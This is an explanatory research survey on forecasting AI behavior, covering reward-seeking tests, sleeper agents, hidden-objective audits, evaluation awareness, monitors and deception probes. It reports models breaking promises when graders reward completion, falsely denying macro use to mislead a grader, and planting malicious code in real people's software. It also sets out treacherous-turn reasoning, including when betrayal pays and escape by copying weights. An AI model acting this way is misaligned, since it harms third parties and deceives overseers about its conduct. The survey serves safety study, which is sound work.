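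Several traits can earn the same reward. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran to the right anyway. Someone who knew the training levels could have identified both possible goals, reaching the coin and running to the right, but could not have predicted which one the agent would learn. Brown and Young (2026) have begun to study this systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, comparing over 100 sequences of training tasks and testing the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

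Other researchers have borrowed mathematics from population genetics. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers a common form of RL in which a network writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is how far its score lies above the group's average, in standard deviations. If a share π of answers show some behavior, and their average advantage is *Ā*, then each batch of training strengthens the behavior by

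Δθ = κη · π · *Ā*

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Advantages average out to zero within a group. So if the behavior scores *g* standard deviations above the alternatives, *Ā* is (1 − π)*g*, and the gain is proportional to π(1 − π)*g*. For the same *g*, a behavior found in half the answers therefore gains about 25 times as much per batch as one found in 1% of them. A behavior that never occurs gains nothing, however well it would have scored.

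The developers predicted changes in behaviors more accurately from prevalence and advantage together than from prevalence alone. They also compared the reward gains they had predicted before RL with the actual gains across 318 training runs. Such forecasts are useful because a developer can make them before paying for the training. But they concern gains on the rewards used in training, and a network might behave differently where nobody is scoring it.

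A trait can also spread without being what the grader wants. Geneticists say that a gene hitchhikes when it spreads because it sits near a useful one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the equivalent in a small mathematical model, using the Price equation:

*T*ₜ₊₁ − *T*ₜ = Cov(ωₜ, *s*)

Here *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is how strongly an answer shows it, and ω is the factor by which one step of training multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers are flattering (*s* = 1) and half aren't (*s* = 0). If training makes each flattering answer 20% more likely and each other answer 20% less likely, the covariance of *s* and ω is 0.1, and the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60%. The increase is the same whether the grader rewards flattery itself or rewards accuracy and the flattering answers happened to be more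 accurate.

The equation is exact, but it can forecast the effect of a training step only if someone can estimate ω beforehand. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to measure the pressures behind such changes. It introduces the Trait Selection Decomposition framework and reports tests of it in several RL setups.

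Training might favor reward-seeking, a strategy of working out what the grader wants and doing that. Thinking about the grader can help on any task, whereas a trick for passing one kind of coding test works only on that kind of test. More varied training should therefore make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* explores this hypothesis with a toy model. In that model, more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and each tenfold drop in that probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

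### Testing for reward-seeking

A network that tries to please its grader and one that does what its developers intended behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changed what networks believed about the grader.

Programmers using the language Python can put text in single or double quotation marks, and it makes no difference to the program. The researchers trained one copy of a network on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If *R* is the share of programs that mostly use double quotes, the measure is

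*R*(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − *R*(grader prefers single, users prefer double)

A positive gap means that the network follows the grader's preference. They usually reported the gap in log-odds so that they could compare common habits with rare ones. The documents had to mention both parties because, in early experiments that described only one party's preference, networks often generalized that preference to the others.

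Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three networks, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each network had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the network trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that network's training, which had been the hardest to get right, but the result suggests that small differences in the method's results are difficult to interpret.

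They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during the run. Preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less, so the network was not just becoming more responsive to authorities in general. The growth was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

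The most striking result involved honesty. In one task the network had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finish a job that was hard to complete without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
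| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint looked more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was to its advantage, and much less honest when it didn't. A developer who tested only the first case would have wrongly concluded that the late checkpoint was more honest.

This supports the fairly specific off-distribution prediction that the late checkpoint's honesty will change if it comes to believe the grading has changed. It gives much less idea of what the network will do when it believes nobody is grading it, because the approval it was pursuing is then undefined, as Højmark and colleagues point out. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, since a network might think about graders while coding but not in ordinary conversation.

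The historical explanation for the result is plausible but hasn't been shown to hold generally. Networks that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader, though the size of the increase varied widely. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers had published versions from before and after RL, and found no effect. Olmo may have had too little RL, or the wrong kind. Either way, knowing that a network went through RL isn't enough to conclude that it seeks reward.

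### One recipe, many networks

Someone who knows a model's full training procedure may still not know how a particular run will turn out. In 2020 Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on sentences like those in their training data. But on pairs that swapped subject and object, where they had to recognize, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

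The networks trained on parentheses later split in a similar way, although their settings also differed. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Zhong trained a small chatbot, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the chatbot chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Half of the runs used one wording of the reward request and half used another, but the results varied far more than the wording did. Before training, the chatbot always denied having feelings. Afterwards, some versions claimed to have them, one wrote strings of hyphenated words, and another said that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project. Letting a chatbot set its own reward probably magnifies small early differences, so runs should vary less with an external grader.

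Training history can still give odds. If 30 of 100 runs learn a bad rule, 30% is a sensible estimate for the next run. But anyone relying on that run will want to know whether it learned the bad rule, and that depends on its weights. Training affects a finished network's behavior only through the weights, so two networks with the same weights would behave identically whatever their histories. Someone who fully understood the weights could ignore the history. Nobody does, so the history remains useful, and it is the main evidence about how a network that hasn't been trained yet will behave.

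### When testers can simulate the change

Behavioral evidence is strongest when testers can create the new conditions. For example, they can test whether a chatbot refuses Welsh-language requests for help with weapons by having someone write such requests. If *n* random requests produce no failures, the usual upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate applies to requests of that kind. The testers don't need a theory of how the chatbot works or how it came to work that way.

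Other changes are harder to imitate. A test of whether a network would misuse its control of a power station has to use a fake power station, and the network may notice. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem when they stated the grader's preference in the prompt. In one transcript they selected, GPT-5.5 took the conflict between the grader's and users' preferences to be a test and wrote the code that users preferred. This problem was one reason they put the preferences into training documents instead.

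Developers increasingly use AI systems as auditors, which invent scenarios to test another network for bad behavior. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that these auditors often produce unrealistic scenarios and largely fail against networks trained to resist them. Rosu and Wang used RL to improve a small auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5. Their first reward favored worrying findings, and the auditor learned to manufacture them. When a judge compared pairs of investigations instead, the auditor's realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about level with the larger Opus 4.6. Better auditors will widen the range of conditions that testers can imitate, but the auditor still has to generate the right scenario.

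Nobody can test a network that hasn't been trained yet. Apollo Research, which used to concentrate on testing networks for scheming, now puts more effort into studying how training produces it. It wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* that tests of current networks "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do."

### Combining the evidence

A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays relied on signs of which hospital had taken them. Someone reviewing its training history could have suspected this after noticing that pneumonia was much more common at some of the hospitals than at others. But the history wouldn't have shown whether the classifier had learned the shortcut. Testing it on X-rays from a new hospital could have revealed a drop in accuracy, but not its cause. Ablating whatever the network used to recognize hospitals could have confirmed the cause, but only if someone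 had already thought to look for it.

Researchers have started to combine evidence in this way for reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which probes showed that the network represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on. The difference grew during RL. When researchers steered the network away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. Together, the three findings are much stronger evidence than the probe results alone that the network was using this information to earn reward.

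Agreement between different kinds of evidence is worth less when they have the same blind spot. Suppose someone has altered a chatbot's early training data so that it misbehaves when given a secret password, and the password never comes up during RL. The chatbot's response to the password then never affects its reward, so an analysis of the rewards would give no warning. Testers who don't know the password would see nothing wrong either, so both methods would wrongly indicate that the chatbot is safe.

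## What would have to be known to foresee a treacherous turn?

A secret password that triggers bad behavior is a fixed string of characters, so somebody might find or leak it. A network could instead behave badly whenever it predicted that nobody would catch or stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Suppose an AI system's aims conflict with its developers'. While the system is weak, the developers can retrain it or shut it down if it misbehaves, so it serves its own aims best by cooperating. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it no longer has that reason to cooperate, and it strikes without warning. A system with harmless aims also cooperates during testing, so good behavior in tests does not distinguish the two. Bostrom adds that the hostile system's record may even improve as it becomes more capable.

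Bayes' rule shows how little the tests would then be worth:

odds of hostility after the tests = odds before × P(passes | hostile) / P(passes | safe)

If both kinds of network would certainly pass, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A developer who began with a 5% suspicion should still have it after the network passes ten thousand tests. The usual bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate still holds, but only for situations that the network classifies as tests.

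### A shift that the network defines

Most of the off-distribution changes discussed so far, such as a new language or a new year, are ones a researcher can describe without knowing anything about the network. A treacherous turn is different. Let *p* be the chance of success that the network sees in turning on its developers, *G* what it would gain by succeeding and *L* what it would lose by failing, both measured by its own aims. Turning pays when

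*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If failure would be nine times as bad for the network as success would be good, it should wait to act until it is more than 90% confident of success. Its confidence depends on its abilities, what it knows about its developers and how real its surroundings look. It could therefore act in one situation and wait in another, even if the two look identical to a tester.

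Nobody should create a situation in which a hostile network could really win, and a simulated one works as a test only if the network fails to distinguish it from a real one. This is a severe form of the extrapolator's circle, because directly observing the behavior to be predicted would mean letting the treacherous turn happen.

The argument assumes a patient and competent planner. A network that acquired bad aims before it could hide them well would probably reveal them, which would warn its developers. That seems plausible for early systems. But the warning helps only if the developers respond by removing the aims. If they just train the network until they no longer catch it misbehaving, it may still have those aims.

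### The parts of a turn

To make the turn Bostrom describes, a network would need an aim that extends beyond its current task. It would also need to represent whether anyone is watching or whether it could succeed, and its behavior would have to depend on that representation.

Foreseeing a treacherous turn requires knowing an AI's goals, because they would let someone predict its behavior in situations that don't exist yet. Some of the evidence for those goals has to come from the network's internal mechanisms, since different goals can lead to the same behavior under supervision. But a network doesn't have to store a goal in any one place, and a goal that researchers identify on coding tasks may have no influence on other tasks.

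Misjudging an AI's goal even slightly could be disastrous. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by working well, but later it becomes clever enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. The AI never hid anything, so a search for concealment would have found nothing. To foresee the change, someone would have had to know that its goal was the sponsor's happiness by any means.

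A representation of being watched is probably the easiest part to find, since networks represent many features of their inputs. Finding it doesn't establish that it is part of the mechanism behind anything the network does. A chatbot can register that a question comes from a benchmark and answer exactly as it would have anyway. Whether a network is being watched also doesn't settle whether it will turn, because an unwatched network may still have no chance of success, and a powerful one might turn while being watched.

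The link between the network's belief that it has an opportunity and its conduct is the hardest part to study. If the network has never held that belief, the link has never had a visible effect, and recording activations during ordinary tests won't reveal it. As with a password check, researchers could set the representation of being watched to "unwatched" by hand and see whether the network's conduct changes. Bad behavior would be a strong reason to distrust the network, but good behavior would be weaker evidence, because the researchers might have changed the wrong representation.

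There might also be no stored link to find. A network that can plan could work out, the first time a real opportunity came up, that betrayal would serve its aim. It would do this with the same parts it uses to plan a software project, and those parts would not look suspicious beforehand. The whole mechanism would be the aim and the network's general ability to reason, so a catalog of circuits that had misbehaved in the past would be empty.

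### Foreseeing a turn and catching one

To foresee a treacherous turn, researchers have to say before any opportunity arises that the network would turn, and roughly under what conditions. Catching one requires much less knowledge because they only have to notice when the relevant state appears, which could be a moment before the network acts. A monitor can detect that state even if nobody understands the network's aim, provided that the monitor's signal still indicates that state in the new situation.

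It also leaves less time to respond. A monitor may be able to stop a chatbot's answer before a user sees it, but it is less useful against a network that has already copied its weights elsewhere, or one that does harm through many small steps that look innocent. Guaranteeing that no turn will ever happen requires more than either, because ruling out a behavior takes a nearly complete explanation.

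The sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024 behave badly depending on the year in the prompt, though nobody trained an aim into them. Later that year, Anthropic researchers tried a simple probe on such networks. They asked the network whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" once and "no" once, and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction. On a new prompt, they measured how far the activations pointed in that direction just before the network answered.

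These scores separated the prompts on which the network was about to misbehave from the rest with an AUC-ROC above 0.99. That was impressive for such a crude method, which used no examples of the misbehavior and no knowledge of what triggered it. But the probe worked on prompts that already contained the trigger, so it could catch the misbehavior without being able to foresee it. The researchers also warned that the signal might be so clear only because of how they built the networks.

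### An audit for a hidden aim

A blind audit that Anthropic ran in 2025 came closer to foresight, because the auditors were looking for a network's objective. One group of researchers gave the network a hidden objective, and four teams who didn't know what it was tried to find it. Three succeeded, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the network. The fourth team failed; it could converse with the network but had no access to its weights or training data.

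*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network got its objective. The network was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and its training text included invented documents about a nonexistent Oxford study. According to the documents, the study found that reward models, the automatic graders used in training, share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the network to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

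The network also acted on the five preferences it had never practiced. An auditor who knew that the network did whatever it thought its graders liked could have predicted this from the invented study, but a list of the 47 practiced habits would have given no reason to expect the other five. This is a small example of how knowing a network's aim can support an off-distribution prediction. Unlike in a treacherous turn, though, the auditors could see the network putting chocolate in recipes, so they had symptoms to start from.

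### Reading activations as text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to this network with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. Instead of dictionary entries, it uses a few short passages of English to describe an activation vector. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer *V* turns an activation vector *h* into text, and the reconstructor *R* tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

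‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on summaries of ordinary text written by another chatbot, after which the networks accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to 60 to 80%. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French reduced the figure only slightly, which suggests that the two networks weren't communicating in a private code.

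The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one included a source that wasn't in the passage. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. These claims can be checked against the text the network was processing, but claims about the network's suspicions can't be checked this way.

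In the new audit, the researchers trained the autoencoders only on generic text and gave them to an automated auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the natural language autoencoders, the auditor could find the underlying cause of the problem without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting graders' biases, which connected the habits and is the important part for prediction.

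The result depended heavily on which part of the network the researchers examined. A natural language autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network mentioned biases in reward models. One trained two thirds of the way through often mentioned the individual habits, but not biases in reward models. If the auditor had used only the second autoencoder, failing to find the aim would have been weak evidence that the network didn't have one.

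### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Researchers can use the same tool to look for evaluation awareness, a network's representation that it is being tested, whether or not its written reasoning mentions this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One scenario tested whether the network would resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer named Kyle planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one transcript it didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion. But the descriptions of its activations included the thought that the scenario seemed "designed to manipulate me".

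The descriptions often invent details, so a single transcript is weak evidence. The researchers therefore checked whether measured awareness rose and fell when it should. They sampled 50 random tokens from the network's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of at least one token referred to a test.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* first compares tests with real use. Measured awareness of being tested was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the network never voiced any suspicion. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the network for programming, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

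They then steered the network's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. Measured awareness rose or fell with the steering on all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural, for example by turning a formal chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

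Together these results make it hard to dismiss the measurements as invention, but the measurements don't give the probability that the network assigns to being in a test. If descriptions mentioned a test for only one token in a thousand, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would still mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario it found less awareness than the network openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant sentence, and even descriptions of tokens next to that sentence often failed to mention a test.

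The method currently takes too much compute to use as a constant monitor. Describing each activation vector takes about 500 tokens of text, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A simple probe takes little enough compute to run all the time, but someone has to decide beforehand what it should detect.

### From awareness to conduct

A network that detects it is being tested isn't necessarily hostile. That awareness is worrying if it causes the network to behave better than it otherwise would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a harmless example. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after giving it instructions that included a line of code rewarding even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

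The autoencoder's descriptions did mention the grading. The researchers edited them to describe a penalty for even numbers, then converted both the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They added the difference to the network's activations at a single token. The network then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind, which supports the claim that a representation of the grading influenced the answer. However, the behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the network.

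Developers now look for such links in safety tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. In its own audit of the model, Anthropic used internal readouts to check whether awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The readouts showed this connection in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

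As cheema objects, this doesn't establish how much awareness changed the network's behavior, or in which direction. A choice can be harmless, such as remarking that the scenario looks artificial. To measure the effect, researchers would have to reduce the network's awareness of the test and count how often it then misbehaves. They could reduce it by steering the network, which risks putting it in an abnormal state, or by making the test more realistic.

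Suspicion of being tested can also make an AI behave worse, contrary to what Bostrom's argument would suggest. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of the situation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed.

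So the network's stated belief about whether the situation was real didn't reliably control what it did. A monitor that read this belief perfectly could still have predicted the attacks badly. Newer Claude networks behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Both explanations predict the same behavior in tests but may predict different behavior outside them, which is a much milder version of the problem Bostrom described.

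### Flaws that nobody planted

Most of the successes above involve test-case networks, and planted flaws are probably easier to find than flaws that arise naturally in training. The network in the 2025 audit was trained on documents that described its objective in plain English. That probably made the objective easier for a verbalizer to put into words, especially because the verbalizer began as a copy of the same network. An objective that developed through millions of small rewards might have no name and no single location in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be impossible to verbalize, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor.

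Researchers who plant a flaw in a network know it is there, so they can tell whether an auditor has found it. If auditors find nothing in an ordinary network, either the network is sound or they missed something, and they have no direct way to tell which. Planted flaws could in some respects be harder to find, since researchers can train a network to hide its flaw more thoroughly than ordinary training would. But auditors learn more from missing a flaw hidden this way than from finding it.

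The tools have found some flaws that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or Arabic. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the network kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker, often before any clue in the message. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its program falsely saying it hadn't used one. The descriptions suggested that the line was meant to mislead a grader.

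These investigations are encouraging because nobody knew the answers in advance, but each could start from something visibly odd. A network waiting for an opportunity would give auditors no such starting point, so they would have to search its ordinary behavior for an aim that hadn't yet affected that behavior.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes misalignment that pervades a network's behavior from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It judges severe, unknown misalignment of the pervasive kind very unlikely in the networks it covers. Part of the evidence is experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to produce bad networks. The report says this experience alone makes such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". That caution seems right, because deliberately planted flaws might differ greatly from those that arise naturally.

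### Amodei's MRI and Nanda's doubts

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for an "MRI for AI" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a network, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again. Amodei said he would bet strongly on reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

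His main reason is that nobody can tell from a network's behavior whether it is deceitful. Asking it is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but they aren't dependable. He also thought progress had been fast enough to justify optimism, since researchers had gone from understanding a few neurons to finding more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. But by his estimate, even a small network may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case researchers had found at most about 3% of them.

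Neel Nanda used to hold a similar view, but in 2025 he argued that no current approach, including interpretability, would provide highly reliable safeguards against systems much more intelligent than people. He tentatively defined "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He accepts that outputs are easy to fake, but objects that people demand near-certainty from behavioral tests while forgiving equally deep problems in interpretability. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth about a network to measure their progress against. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases, and failing to find deception is far from proving that there is none.

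Nanda thinks interpretability is still worth pursuing as one safeguard among several. Probes that take little compute could run first and trigger slower checks that take more. Researchers could also steer a network to treat a test as real use, which would make behavioral tests more informative. Even a mediocre method helps if its errors differ from those of the other methods.

Some readers thought Nanda was too pessimistic. One replied that training puts much more pressure on a network's outputs than on its internals, so the internals may remain less misleading even if the outputs become polished. This is a good argument for looking inside, but it is weaker if developers train against what the tools show, and it doesn't help with anything the tools miss. Another reply was that if researchers understood 99.9% of a network, they could run only that part. Nanda disagreed, at least by current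 standards of understanding, because the part researchers thought they had explained could include things nobody had noticed. He said he might agree under a stricter standard, but he doubted that meeting it was feasible and worried that something dangerous might emerge from many parts that each made sense individually.

A third reply was that developers don't need a full account, only to know whether each new network is more or less deceptive than the last. That would be much easier if the measurements stayed comparable. But comparing generations also requires extrapolating, and Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could reach more than 99% confidence off distribution on new generations of networks.

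Nanda has not become more hopeful about the original ambition since then. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, summarized his view as "the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead", though Nanda said he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI systems might achieve if they worked on the problem.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the slogans suggest. Amodei wanted a scan that finds most problems and, as Nanda acknowledged, never claimed that interpretability was the only way to find them. Nanda doubts that interpretability can rule out the last few problems in systems that may be working against the search. A scan could meet Amodei's goal and still miss a treacherous turn, because a hidden aim is the kind of problem that might remain. The evidence from 2026 fits this reading fairly well. Natural language autoencoders found things that earlier tools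 had missed, but Anthropic still warned in its August risk report that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected.

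## Can internal signals reveal deception and manipulation?

A network with a hidden aim may behave normally until it has an opportunity to act on that aim, leaving auditors nothing odd to investigate. They can still ask the network about its aims, and it will presumably deny having a hidden one. If a detector could identify the denial as a lie from the network's activations, it would expose the aim before it affected anything besides that answer.

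### Lying and believing

Lying is commonly defined as saying something false while believing it to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to claim that the sky is green. The network is lying only if it still believes that the sky isn't green. Training may instead have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex.

So a lie detector needs some account of what a network believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect from a network's activations whether a statement was true. The probes did well on statements like those they were trained on, but often failed on statements containing the word "not". They had probably learned to detect something that was only correlated with truth in their training data.

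Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four requirements for calling an internal state a belief:

- Accuracy: the state generally matches the facts on subjects the network knows about.
- Coherence: the network doesn't treat both a sentence and its negation as true, for example.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state represents belief across different subjects.
- Use: the network relies on the state in deciding what to say or do.

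The last requirement is close to constitutive relevance, and it is the one that a successful probe does least to establish.

Most lie-detection experiments use looser criteria for belief. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) count a network as believing a statement if the conversation so far contains clear evidence for it, if the network affirms it once researchers remove whatever was pushing the network to say the opposite, or if the network's training required it to take the statement as true. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* describes MASK, a test that uses the second of these criteria. Researchers ask the network several questions under normal conditions, then put it under pressure and check whether its answer changes.

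A changed answer isn't always a lie, though. A network playing a company's press officer might, in some sense, believe what the press officer would believe. A network might also have been unsure and changed its mind. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to recheck the answers they had labeled as lies or truths, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

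Testing a lie detector is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers need lies that they already know to be lies, and establishing what the network believes is itself a kind of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose.

### Early probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained simple probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other consisted of short roleplays. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations where the network deceived someone.

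The probe distinguished lies from honest answers with an AUC-ROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers, according to the researchers' summary. They still thought this wasn't good enough for a robust defense. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

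The probe also responded far less to ordinary chat unrelated to deception. Apollo Research, which did the work, took this as a sign that the probe may partly detect text related to deception, whether or not anyone is deceiving. Such a probe might flag an honest answer to the question "Are you deceiving me?" because of the topic.

Other tests of similar probes gave very mixed results. *Among Us* (2025) had networks play a game in which some players must deceive the others. Probes trained on instructions to pretend to be dishonest scored above 0.95 in the game, even when the probes read only the deceptive statement. But *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) reports raising the average score on ten sets of deceptive answers by 0.108, or 20.5%, which implies that the standard probe averaged only about 0.53, close to guessing. The improvement came from matching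 the training instructions to different kinds of deception, and no single probe was best for all of them.

### Networks trained to hide what they believe

Cooney and colleagues, who work at AISI, ran the most careful test of whether detectors carry over from lies that researchers request to lies that training has instilled. They compared four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the network's written reasoning, but not the instructions that told it to lie.
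- Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reads activations from the answer itself.
- A new probe called Did-You-Lie asks the network afterwards whether it lied, and reads the activations at its yes or no.
- A fourth detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.

They first asked 31 networks, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, trivia questions they could answer correctly, with a prompt that encouraged either lying or honesty. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable networks.

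For the second test they needed networks with hidden beliefs. They looked at seven families of existing test-case networks and found only limited evidence that these held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so they trained 13 of their own, of seven types. One type believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When the user asks it to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it uses the feminine form. When the user asks directly about their gender, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this.

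The researchers kept only answers where the reasoning clearly showed the belief. They also checked whether the belief affected new tasks in which gender mattered only indirectly. It did in 60% of cases for networks built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% for those built on Qwen 3.6, higher rates than in earlier test-case networks of this kind.

The table gives the median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

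| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC-ROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The judge did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected lies that were evident from the written reasoning, which favored a detector that reads the reasoning. The judge would probably do worse on a network whose written reasoning left out evidence of its lies.

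To find out why the other detectors failed, Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary networks the same secret about the user's gender in an instruction, instead of training it into them. The Did-You-Lie probe then scored 0.85, so its failure on the trained networks probably came from the training. The other two still did poorly, so they seem to have trouble with this kind of lie even without the training.

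Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope, that they will be useful alongside other auditing tools, still looks plausible. The stronger hope is that they will support claims such as "this network does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence, which Cooney and colleagues consider far out of reach for current methods.

### A much larger training set

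Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, reported considerably better results. They trained probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. In nearly all of them, the conversation or common knowledge shows whether the assistant's last statement is false, so researchers don't have to work out what a particular network internally represents as true.

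Their probes read activations from six layers, usually after a follow-up question. For "Did you respond truthfully?", the researchers insert each of the two possible answers in turn and take the difference between the probe's scores:

contrast = score after "Yes" − score after "No"

This removes whatever the rest of the conversation contributes equally to both scores, such as its topic, so it should help with the problem Apollo noticed.

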